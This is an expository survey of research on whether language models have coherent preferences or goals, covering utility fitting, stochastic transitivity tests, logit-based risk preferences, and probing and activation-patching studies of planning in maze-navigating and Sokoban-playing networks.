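Researchers can ask a language model the same question thousands of times, each time in a new conversation, so they can measure its preferences in far more detail than a person's. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues made models choose between pairs of outcomes and looked for a utility function that fitted the choices. The 510 outcomes covered 30 categories, including personal finances, global politics and the well-being of humans.

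A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so an ordinary utility function would soon fail. Mazeika and colleagues used a random utility model instead. It gives each outcome a fixed utility, adds a random amount to it at every choice, and assumes that the chooser takes whichever total is higher. Their version, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, draws the random amounts from a bell curve. A close relative, the Bradley-Terry model, has a simpler formula for the probability of choosing outcome i over outcome j:

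$$P(i \text{ over } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}$$

If A, B and C have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the chooser takes A over B 73% of the time, B over C equally often, and A over C 88% of the time. A researcher fits the model by finding the utilities that make the observed choices most probable, then checks how well those utilities predict choices that weren't used in the fitting.

The sizes of these utilities come from how reliably the chooser picks one outcome over another, so they don't mean quite what they mean in the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, where they come from preferences among gambles. If every choice were perfectly reliable, the data would determine only the order of the outcomes, and the gaps between their utilities would come from the fitting method.

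Mazeika and colleagues concluded that language models have coherent preferences, and that larger and more capable models have more coherent ones. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports that Mazeika and colleagues checked for transitivity, for consistency with expected utility, and for consistent rates of exchange between goods. Developers presumably never intended some of the preferences, such as valuing people of some nationalities above others. This raised the worry that models were acquiring goals of their own.

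Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the procedure with seven newer models, among them DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They used four lists of outcomes. One was about saving the lives of some number of people of a given religion, another of people of a given country, and a third of animals of a given species. The fourth consisted of political policies. For each model and list, they fitted utilities to thousands of choices and tested them on 459 to 701 held-out pairs. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices on these pairs on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

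The numbers of lives probably made some choices easy to predict. In the religion list they ran from 1 to 1,000, so always picking the larger number would presumably do well. But the average was still 92.1% for the policies, which contained no such numbers. Every model put at least one of a total ban on abortion, mass deportation and a wider death penalty among its three least preferred policies. Two models, GLM-5.1 and MiMo V2.5 Pro, ranked saving one artificial intelligence about level with saving one cockroach, at the bottom of the species list.

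### Working for a preferred outcome

Someone who cares about an outcome will usually work harder to bring it about. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models likewise work harder for the outcomes they pick in forced choices. They told each model that it was entering a writing competition, and that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its entry won. The two versions of the prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking.

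The models wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, incident reports and translations from Chinese. Three other language models judged each pair of entries without seeing what the sponsor had promised. They were given each pair in both orders and could declare a tie. Each combination of model, task and list had 75 pairs, which made 8,400 comparisons in total, and 3,865 of these produced a winner.

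Entries written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the decided comparisons, with a 95% interval from 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

A result like this could mean only that the judges can't tell good work from bad, or that the models can't write any better. To check, Zhou and Ackerman ran the same competition with other changes to the prompt:

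| Change to the prompt | Compared with | Wins for the changed prompt | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Added instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
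| Preferred outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The instruction to try hard worked in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It also changed the text in ways that don't depend on a judge's taste. Incident reports became 66 words longer on average, whereas a preferred outcome lengthened them by fewer than 2 words. The models could therefore do better, and the judges could detect the improvement.

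The last row of the table shows that telling the models to try hard improved their work when the prize was care at a children's hospital, so they had not been doing their best for that prize without the instruction. Offering a preferred outcome brought no such improvement. This rules out the explanation that the models wrote equally well for both outcomes because they were ideal maximisers with no reason to save effort. Such a maximiser would do its best every time, since saving one life is still better than saving none. With policies, a maximiser also has a reason to lose on purpose if the sponsor would fund something worse than the present state of affairs, but the preferred side showed no reliable advantage there either.

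Zhou and Ackerman also found that a wider gap between the two fitted utilities did not reliably raise the preferred side's share of wins. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference. The models solved 57.7% of a set of programming problems when a preferred outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a dispreferred one was, and 57.3% when none was.

The null result does not rule out a small effect, since the interval reaches 53.6%. The models may not have treated the sponsor as real, and the instruction to focus solely on the topic could have led them to disregard the prize. The results for harmful outcomes weaken both explanations but don't refute them, because the models did worse work under the same kind of prompt. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes as ones that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and removed outright refusals before judging. So a promised consequence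 can affect how well a model writes, but an outcome's position in the model's own ranking had no detectable effect within the range they tested.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities are not desires of the kind that move animals to act, and that a troubling ranking is therefore not necessarily a safety problem. But a preference can do harm without affecting effort. They cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. A model that ranks nationalities could be dangerous if someone asks it to allocate aid, even if the ranking has little effect on how well it writes essays. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most capable models, which would have cost too much.

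### One ordering or several

A random utility model can absorb occasional reversals as noise, but it can't absorb every pattern of them. Suppose a chooser takes A over B with probability 0.73 and B over C with the same probability. If each outcome has a fixed utility, the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so the chooser should take A over C at least as reliably as it makes either of the other choices. In symbols, if $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half, then

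$$p_{AC}\ge \max(p_{AB},\,p_{BC})$$

This condition, called strong stochastic transitivity, is stricter than ordinary transitivity. A chooser that takes A over C 60% of the time has no circular preference, since it favours A over B, B over C and A over C, but it falls 13 percentage points short of the condition. More noise would not explain the shortfall, because noise of the same size on every outcome pulls all three probabilities towards one half and keeps them in the same order.

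Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on four sets of 50 items. In two sets, which had correct answers, the models had to pick the American city with more people or the isotope with the longer half-life. In the other two, which called for judgment, they had to pick the funnier joke or the person a driverless car should sacrifice. The driverless car scenarios came from the Moral Machine, a large online experiment in which people answered the same kind of question. The models saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

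The researchers then estimated how many violations noise alone would produce. They ranked the items by how often each won, and fitted the closest curve on which a larger difference in rank score never lowers the chance of winning. They used this curve to simulate 1,000 sets of answers. In nearly every case, the models' real answers broke the condition by more than the simulated ones. The excess remained when the researchers looked at one wording and one order at a time, so mixing prompts did not cause it.

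One model, GPT-OSS 20B, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several orderings, each consistent in itself, and draws one of them at random for each answer. This is the company board again, whose members each had consistent preferences while their majority votes ran in a circle. If a model uses each member's ordering a third of the time, it will choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each with a probability of two thirds. In general, the probability of choosing i over j is

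$$p_{ij}=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+(1-\alpha_k)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_{ik}-\theta_{jk})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how often the model uses ordering k, $\theta_{ik}$ is the score of item i in that ordering, and $\alpha_k$ is the chance that the model chooses at random. The fitting procedure allows up to five orderings and favours fewer. The researchers count them with a measure that equals 2 when two orderings have equal weight, and about 1.4 when one has 90% of the weight and the other 10%.

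| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

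*The fitting procedure did not settle properly, so these counts are less reliable.

On the moral dilemmas, one ordering is enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, and it protects children and pregnant women and sacrifices executives and criminals. Describing DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices takes nearly five orderings, and five is the most the procedure allows. That figure is better read as "many", since in trials on artificial data the procedure recovered up to four orderings well but became less accurate with five. The human answers required 2.57 orderings. The largest human ordering, with 59% of the weight, resembled Gemma 4's, while another, with 26%, protected doctors and executives at the expense of children.

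In most cases, the mixture also predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering on pairs that were not used to fit it, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives. This counters the objection that five orderings will always fit better than one because they have more numbers to adjust.

It is less clear that the orderings are rival systems of values, though the comparison with a board suggests this. Some models also needed several orderings for questions about city populations, which don't involve values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver 41st out of 50 cities in its main ordering and 3rd in two others. These placements seem to reflect confusion about Denver, and a fitted ordering represents confusion in the same way as a moral conviction. Chawla and colleagues accept this reading for the factual questions. They also acknowledge that they have no independent check on the orderings,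 such as a comparison with the models' written reasoning.

A violation of strong stochastic transitivity does not prove that a model has more than one ordering. The test assumes that the noise on each item is independent of the noise on the others, and Chawla and colleagues list correlated noise among the limits of their method. Thornley's example of a Fabergé egg and an album shows how much this matters. If a model's valuation of the egg varies from one answer to the next, but an extra dollar always counts in favour, the model will choose the egg plus a dollar over the egg 99% of the time, choose evenly between the egg and the album, and choose the egg plus a dollar over the album perhaps 51% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires at least 99% in the last case. The model falls far short of that only because two of the options share their noise, but a preferential gap would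 produce the same percentages.

Gemma 4 31B's choices on the moral dilemmas fit a single ordering but still violate the condition by more than independent noise allows, so something other than a mixture must produce at least some of the violations.

### Seven versions of the same outcome

The tests so far use a fixed list of outcomes. Ajayi and colleagues instead asked whether a model's preferences extend sensibly to new outcomes. Except in unusual cases, someone who prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B.

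The researchers took outcomes from the list in *Utility Engineering* and had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder of seven. A ladder about a recession, for example, would run from the most severe to the mildest. Another model, GPT-5.5, checked the ladders, and 100 of 146 were kept. The researchers then had the tested model choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, asking 20 times per pair. Each ladder and statement together give a curve of seven numbers, showing how often the model chose each version over the statement. A curve passes if it never falls as the versions improve.

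Across 16 configurations of ten models, an average of 59.5% of curves passed. The highest pass rate was 80.1%, for Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. But when the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time.

Ajayi and colleagues infer that earlier work overstated the coherence of these models. However, their test is deliberately strict, because one small dip fails a whole curve. A model that chose the fourth version 50% of the time and the fifth 48% of the time would fail even if the rest of the curve rose steadily. If each of the six steps on a curve passes independently with a probability of 92%, all six pass about 60% of the time, which is close to the average they found. The lowest score, 10.1%, came from a model that had not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers read its preferences from its internal probabilities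 instead of counting answers, and even the slightest dip would show up in such fine-grained numbers. Its curves otherwise followed a rising line about as closely as those of the best models.

The test can also be too lenient. A program that always chose the unrelated statement would pass every time, because all its curves would be flat. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest share of passes but the lowest share of curves with a statistically clear upward trend, at 58%. Some of its flat curves will be reasonable, because the unrelated statement can be better or worse than every version on the ladder. Still, a high score partly measures how seldom the model changes its answer.

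This complicates the paper's finding that reasoning makes models more coherent. Reasoning raised the pass rate from 25.3% to 58.2% for the smallest GPT-5.4 model, from 54.1% to 74.3% for the middle one, and from 41.3% to 58.6% for the largest. In all three, it also reduced the share of curves with a clear upward trend. Reasoning may have made these models more decisive as well as more consistent. In another model, GLM-4.5, reasoning lowered the pass rate from 79.5% to 70.7%.

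The results also varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce disagreements in their training text, where there would be more disagreement about freedom. That is plausible, but the first category contained only four ladders and the second only three, so a few badly written ladders could account for much of the difference.

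### Utilities for the letters A and B

Economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster found a way to read a model's preferences directly from the numbers it computes. A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each possible next token it computes a score, called a logit, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i)=\frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

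In this formula, $u_i$ is the score of token i, and $\tau$ is a setting called temperature. Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this rule gives exactly the same probabilities as a random utility model that adds to each score a random amount from a certain distribution, multiplied by the temperature, and chooses the token with the highest total.

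Every language model that samples text by this rule is therefore a random utility maximiser over tokens, however it was trained and whatever it writes. Like Shah's construction, this description always fits, so we learn nothing about the model from it alone. Within a single prompt, the scores can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A, because they are numbers. The model can fail a test of consistency only when a researcher compares its scores across different prompts.

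Buchanan and Foster had twelve models choose between investments. Each prompt gave the expected return and risk of two portfolios, labelled A and B, and required a single letter in reply. None of the models reasoned before answering.

The models did well on several of the tests. They all favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. When the researchers gradually improved one portfolio from worse than another to better, every model became indifferent between the two before its preference switched. Their preferences among three portfolios were seldom circular. The lowest score for transitivity was 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, and four models scored a perfect 1.

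They did much worse when only the presentation changed. If the same portfolio is offered under both labels, an unbiased model should choose each letter half the time. The least biased model, Llama 3.1 8B, split its choices about 58 to 42, while several others almost always chose by label. Adding a third portfolio that is plainly worse than the other two should also leave the odds between those two unchanged. (Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which differs from the independence axiom for lotteries.) Scores on this test ranged from 0.920 down to 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B. In a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that the third option changed the odds about fifteenfold.

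Buchanan and Foster argue that the bias towards a label does no harm when the two portfolios are identical, but can decide the choice when they are nearly equal. They therefore presented each pair both ways round and averaged the results before testing for transitivity. The good scores are for these averaged results, whereas a user who asks once gets an answer that includes the bias.

The researchers then fitted a simple utility function in which a portfolio's utility is its expected return minus β times the average of its squared return. A larger β means greater risk aversion. All twelve models' choices were risk-averse, but to different degrees, with β ranging from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3 8B. These differences can change which portfolio is better. For example, a portfolio with an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% has an average squared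 return of 1,000, while one with 16% and 45% has an average of 2,281. Their utilities are 7.0 and 9.2 if β is 0.003, which favours the riskier portfolio, but −1.0 and −9.1 if β is 0.011, which favours the safer one. Two people who delegate the same decision to different models could therefore get different investments.

### Why the findings differ

A utility function can predict a model's choices with 94.4% accuracy even if the model breaks strong stochastic transitivity. Accuracy depends only on which outcome the model favours in each pair, while strong stochastic transitivity also depends on how strongly the model favours it. For example, a single ranking of A, B and C correctly predicts which outcome the chooser with probabilities of 73%, 73% and 60% favours in every pair, but no single set of utilities with independent noise produces those probabilities.

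The consistency of a model's choices also depends on the items being compared. When portfolios are described by two numbers, there is little room for disagreement about what makes one good, and one short formula covers all the cases. People in the moral dilemmas differ in age, sex, profession, pregnancy and whether they are crossing legally. If a model chooses by profession between an athlete and an executive, but by age between either of them and an old woman, its choices can form a cycle even though there is a reason for each. Zhou and Ackerman's lists fall in between, since many of their outcomes differ in the number of lives as well as in who is saved.

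Predicting held-out choices is also a weaker test than it may seem. Zhou and Ackerman held back pairs, but the outcomes in those pairs appeared in hundreds of other choices used for the fit. Their result shows that a model's answers about one list agree with one another. Ajayi and colleagues use ladders to ask about improved and worsened outcomes that were not on the list, which is closer to what someone needs to know before trusting a model in a new situation.

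The evidence that coherence grows with scale is weaker than the evidence that some coherence exists. In the GPT-5.4 family, the middle model passed more often than the largest, with or without reasoning, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B did about as well as the largest with reasoning. The number of orderings for moral dilemmas fell from about two in Gemma 3 12B to one in Gemma 4 31B, but for jokes it rose from one to about three. These results don't refute Mazeika and colleagues, who measured something else across a different set of models. Developers also train many small models to imitate larger ones, as Ajayi and colleagues note, so we can no longer tell much from a model's size about how it came to answer as it does.

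### Systematic errors and scattered ones

Another way to look for a goal is to examine a model's mistakes. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 10. One program always answers 13, and another answers 7 or 13 with equal probability. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first is wrong in the same way every time, as though it were aiming at 13, while the second is right on average and misses to either side. Statisticians separate the two kinds of error as follows:

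$$\text{average squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance measures how far the answers scatter around their average. The first program's error is all bias, and the second's is all variance.

*The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026) applies this split to language models that attempt the same task many times. It defines incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, so the first program scores 0 and the second scores 1. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were often equally coherent or less so. The paper suggests that failures of future AI may therefore resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

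This sense of "coherence" differs from the one in the axioms. A program with circular preferences that accepts the same three swaps every time has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent by this measure even though it loses coins to the trader. A model that picks one of several orderings at random for each answer could have a high variance even if each ordering is consistent.

Incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, can also rise when the variance itself falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 3, and a large model has 1 of each. The large model has less of both kinds of error, and its total error is 2 rather than 12, but its incoherence is 50% rather than 25%. To judge how dangerous a model's systematic errors are, one needs to know the size of the bias as well as its share of the error.

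Even a large bias is uncertain evidence of a goal. A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high is biased but has no goal. A system with a goal can also produce scattered results. If someone sends the stamp-collecting robot to buy milk and it comes back each day with different stamps, a researcher who measures what it brings home will find a great deal of variance, though the robot has pursued one goal throughout. Whether errors count as systematic depends on which features of the result the researcher measures, just as a fitted utility function depends on what the researcher counts as an outcome.

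### A utility function put in by training

Buchanan and Foster also deliberately gave a model a utility function. They chose a value of β, calculated how likely a chooser with that attitude to risk should be to pick each of the two portfolios in each training example, and adjusted the weights of Llama 3.1 8B until its probabilities matched. They did this separately for β = 0.0001, which is close to indifference to risk, and β = 0.0045. Each trained model's choices closely matched its target.

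A good fit does not establish that a program contains a utility function, even here, where the researchers know which function the choices follow. They produced this model in much the same way as the programmer produced the complete table of gambles, by explicitly calculating the right answers and then making the program reproduce them. The network may have learned to subtract β times the average squared return, or it may have learned rough rules about which combinations of return and risk to prefer. Such rules would give nearly the same answers over the range of portfolios in the training examples.

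The logits also don't show whether the network is an explicit maximiser of β-adjusted returns. The last step of the network compares these scores and chooses by them, but the scores belong to the letters A and B, and the same step chooses the next word of a recipe. For the network to be an explicit maximiser of those returns, some earlier part of it would have to represent the two portfolios and score them, and the scores of the letters would have to depend on the result.

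Buchanan and Foster could change their model's β only by retraining it, whereas in an explicit maximiser an engineer could find the number and overwrite it. The utilities that Mazeika and colleagues fitted are even weaker evidence of an explicit maximiser, since nobody put them into the model and they may summarise only how it answers one type of question. Zhou and Ackerman's competition is what one would expect if that is all they summarise. Chawla and colleagues claim only that models behave as if they had several orderings, and make no claim about mechanism. A good fit on any of these tests supports calling a language model an as-if maximiser over the outcomes and prompts that the researchers tried.

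## Evidence from inside trained networks

An explicit maximiser has to contain a model of the possible outcomes of its actions, a score for each outcome, and a comparison of scores that determines what it does. A trained network may have only some of these parts, so researchers have to look for each one separately. For comparison, a weather program predicts outcomes without scoring them, and a thermostat compares two numbers but makes no predictions.

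Finding a piece of information inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Suppose a network reads gambles from photographs, some printed in red ink and some in blue. Its activity may carry the colour through several layers, so a probe could read the colour correctly every time, even if the colour makes no difference to the network's choices. A powerful probe may also compute an answer that the network itself never computed. Researchers can check for this by training the same probe on the network's input and seeing whether it does just as well. To show that the network uses the information, they have to change the activity and see whether the behaviour changes.

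### What a general agent must know

For some agents, a theorem guarantees that an observer can recover a model of outcomes. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that receives a goal as an instruction. The theorem has these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change.
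- The agent has at least two actions, sees the whole state and doesn't act at random.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "find an engineer, then alert them", or several sequences joined by "or". Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The world model consists of the probabilities that each action in each state leads to each next state. An experimenter can extract one of these probabilities by watching the agent's choices. Suppose a lever opens a door on 30% of pulls, and the experimenter doesn't know this. The experimenter gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pulls, or turn right first and then have it open more than k times. The agent can't affect how often the door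 opens, so the best it can do is pick the likelier option. When k is 29, turning right has a 54% chance of success. When k is 30, turning left has a 55% chance. As k increases, a perfect agent therefore switches from right to left at 30, and the experimenter infers that the lever works about 30% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each recovered probability $\hat P$ is limited by

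$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The goal with 100 pulls has a depth of 201, counting one for the first turn, one for each pull and one for each result. For the lever, the limit on the error is about 0.046 if the agent is perfect, and 0.065 if it is only guaranteed to succeed half as often as a perfect one. The agent can miss rare events entirely. If the door opened on one pull in 1,000, the limit would be 0.003, three times the true probability, so the agent might treat the door as permanently shut.

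*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state or act at random. Agents that act at random have to meet a stricter standard, with δ below one half. In the lever example, an agent that chooses its first turn by tossing a coin succeeds half the time whatever the lever does. That is always at least half the best possible chance of success, so the agent would pass with δ at one half even though its choice reveals nothing about the lever.

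How far ahead an agent's goals reach also matters. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can learn nothing useful about the probabilities from an agent that is optimal only for goals about the next state. To choose between two levers, such an agent needs to know which is more likely to work, but not how likely either is to work.

"Contain" has a weak sense here. The experimenter recovers the model by asking the agent questions, without examining its internals, and could recover the same 30% from a complete lookup table. The theorem is about the agent function, so it doesn't establish that a separate part of the program represents outcomes.

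The theorem also doesn't provide a utility function, because the experimenter supplies the goal. Richens and colleagues contrast their algorithm with two familiar procedures. Planning takes a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning takes a policy and a world model and infers the goal. Their algorithm takes a policy and a goal and infers the world model. An agent that will open the door or jam it shut on request needs the same knowledge of the lever for both. The theorem doesn't cover what the agent does when nobody gives it a goal.

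### A map inside a language model

Experiments can test whether a network has an inner model that researchers can find. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* investigates this in GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI. The language model moved through grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells, some open and some walled like mazes. It saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. On the smallest grids, 97% of its moves were optimal, compared with 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference.

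Some grids had a locked door across the path, and the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still collected the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short paths, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since it describes how keys open doors and stresses that the model must pick up the key first. In either case, an observer who saw only the moves might conclude that the model had a goal of collecting keys.

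The researchers looked for an inner map by recording the network's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began its written reasoning. They trained a probe to identify what was in a cell from this activity and the cell's coordinates. It was correct for about 70% of cells. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity, was correct for 39% of cells, compared with 76% for the first probe. Either the network stores the map in a form that is hard to read, or the first probe computes part of the map itself.

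The decoded maps were blurred. They usually labelled the goal's cell correctly, but also labelled several neighbouring cells as the goal. Even on the largest grids, the most likely positions for the agent and the goal were on average less than two steps from the true ones. The probe was worse at finding walls.

The researchers then checked whether the model's mistakes would have been correct on the map decoded from it. They compared each move with the best moves on the true grid and on the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the true grid were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures may come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

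The reverse comparison weakens this conclusion. Of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map, between 61% and 87%, depending on grid size, were right on the true grid. Overall, about 87% of moves were right on the true grid and 82.5% were right on the decoded map. If the model chose its moves using exactly this map, more of them should be right on the map than on the true grid. The researchers reply that picking a single position for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. When they counted a move as right if it suited any of several likely positions, the share of right moves rose above the share for the true grid. But allowing more positions also makes a move more likely to suit one of them by chance.

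Chance also affects the 57.9% figure. In a mostly open grid, two of the four moves are usually right, so a map with the goal in an arbitrary place would make about half of all mistakes look sensible. The actual share was 88% in the sparsest grids where the model made mistakes. In the densest mazes, where often only one move is right, it was a less impressive 37%.

Longer plans were harder to decode. The researchers trained decoders to predict the model's next ten moves all at once, so that an early guess couldn't help with a later one. The best decoder got the first move right 66% of the time using activity from after the written reasoning, and 42% using activity from before it. The earlier activity was better for predicting longer stretches, but the decoder still got the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases and the first seven in 3.8%. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1%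 of the time, but that is a weak baseline because paths often run straight. If a path continues in the same direction at 60% of steps, guessing one direction for all five moves is right about 3% of the time.

None of this shows that the map guides the moves, so the researchers tried activation patching, which means copying activity from one run of a network into another. They used pairs of grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was right in both. In 456 attempts, copying the activity of a single layer never changed the model's move. Copying all the layers at once did change it, whether they copied the activity at the grid's symbols or just before the answer.

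Neither result settles whether the model uses the map. Copying every layer at the grid's symbols gives the network nearly all the information it would have had from reading the other grid, so we would expect its move to change. Copying every layer just before the answer may transfer a decision the network has already made. The failures at single layers could mean that the map is spread over many layers, or that the network rereads the grid while it reasons and never uses the map at the end of the prompt. A more direct test would change only the goal's position on the map, without changing the prompt, and check whether the model heads for the new position.

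### Plans in a box-pushing network

Researchers have run this kind of test on a much smaller network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure or model of the game, but it solves more levels when it gets extra time before its first move.

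In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict, for each square, which way the network would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Other linear probes predicted the direction from which the player would next enter the square. The probes could read only the network's activity for that one square, yet they did far better than probes trained on the board itself.

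Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network takes the short route if nothing is changed. They added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the network then solved by the long route, and the results for random patterns of similar strength.

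| Layer edited | Player's route, probe pattern | Player's route, random pattern | Box's route, probe pattern | Box's route, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results from the random patterns varied widely, but the probes' patterns did much better on average in every layer. The probes' patterns also changed the plan that the probes read on later steps, as one would expect if the network had replanned.

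Bush and colleagues used simple levels for these edits. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar test on hard levels, which found a wide gap between what probes could predict and what edits could change. In the prediction scores below, 100 is perfect.

| What the probe predicts | Prediction score | Edits that changed the action as intended |
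|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which box moves next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Which target gets a box next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was right fairly often, but edits based on it hardly ever worked. Anyone judging it by prediction scores alone would have overestimated its importance. The figure for box directions is conservative, because the network often did not follow an edit when the push would have trapped a box. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked, the figure rose to 82.5%.

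In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues later traced the plan through the network's connections. They describe the network's memory as 96 grids of numbers, called channels, with one number per square. In 59 of them, high numbers mark the squares from which the network will move a box or the player, in most cases in one particular direction. Erasing what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37.

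The network starts a plan by putting high numbers next to the boxes and targets. Its connections then extend each path one square at a time, forwards from a box and backwards from a target, until the two paths meet. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it, so another path can grow. To check this, the researchers forced the numbers at a wall to be positive on one game level, and the network planned a route through the wall.

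This is part of a model of outcomes, because the connections encode where a box ends up after a push and which pushes are impossible. The procedure also works on boards larger than the 10 × 10 ones used in training. On one zigzag level that the researchers could enlarge, the network failed above 15 × 15 because its numbers faded before the paths met. When they multiplied the strength of the connections that maintain its memory by 1.2, it solved versions up to 25 × 25. Such a simple edit would be very unlikely to work if the network had only memorised boards.

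*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* observes that researchers who probe for goals train the probe on some examples of goal-directed systems and hope that it will generalise. Taufeeque and colleagues did find similar channels and connections in four more networks they had trained separately, but all five networks had the same design and played the same game.

Other kinds of network also show evidence of looking ahead. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues found signs that a superhuman chess network looks a few moves ahead, though Bush and colleagues note that this work did not investigate a wider ability to plan. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues found that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing rhymed verse, chooses a later word before writing the words that lead up to it. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the explanations in that work hold only for the prompts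 studied, whereas their own analysis of the connections applies to any board. Choosing a rhyme in advance is planning in a modest sense, but it is not the same as scoring the finished poem.

### Does anything score the outcomes?

Besides choosing a move, the Sokoban network outputs a number that looks exactly like a score, an estimate of the reward still to come. Anyone can read this number without a probe. The training algorithm uses it to judge how well moves turned out, but during play it has no effect on which moves the network chooses.

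In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues used probes to look for a separate value for each plan and didn't find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. In the 2025 study, researchers found a comparison in the connections between channels. When two directions compete at the same square, their numbers suppress each other until only the stronger is left. After the researchers cut the connections between "down" and "right", two rival routes both stayed active. A failed search with probes is therefore weak evidence that a network has no mechanism for comparing plans.

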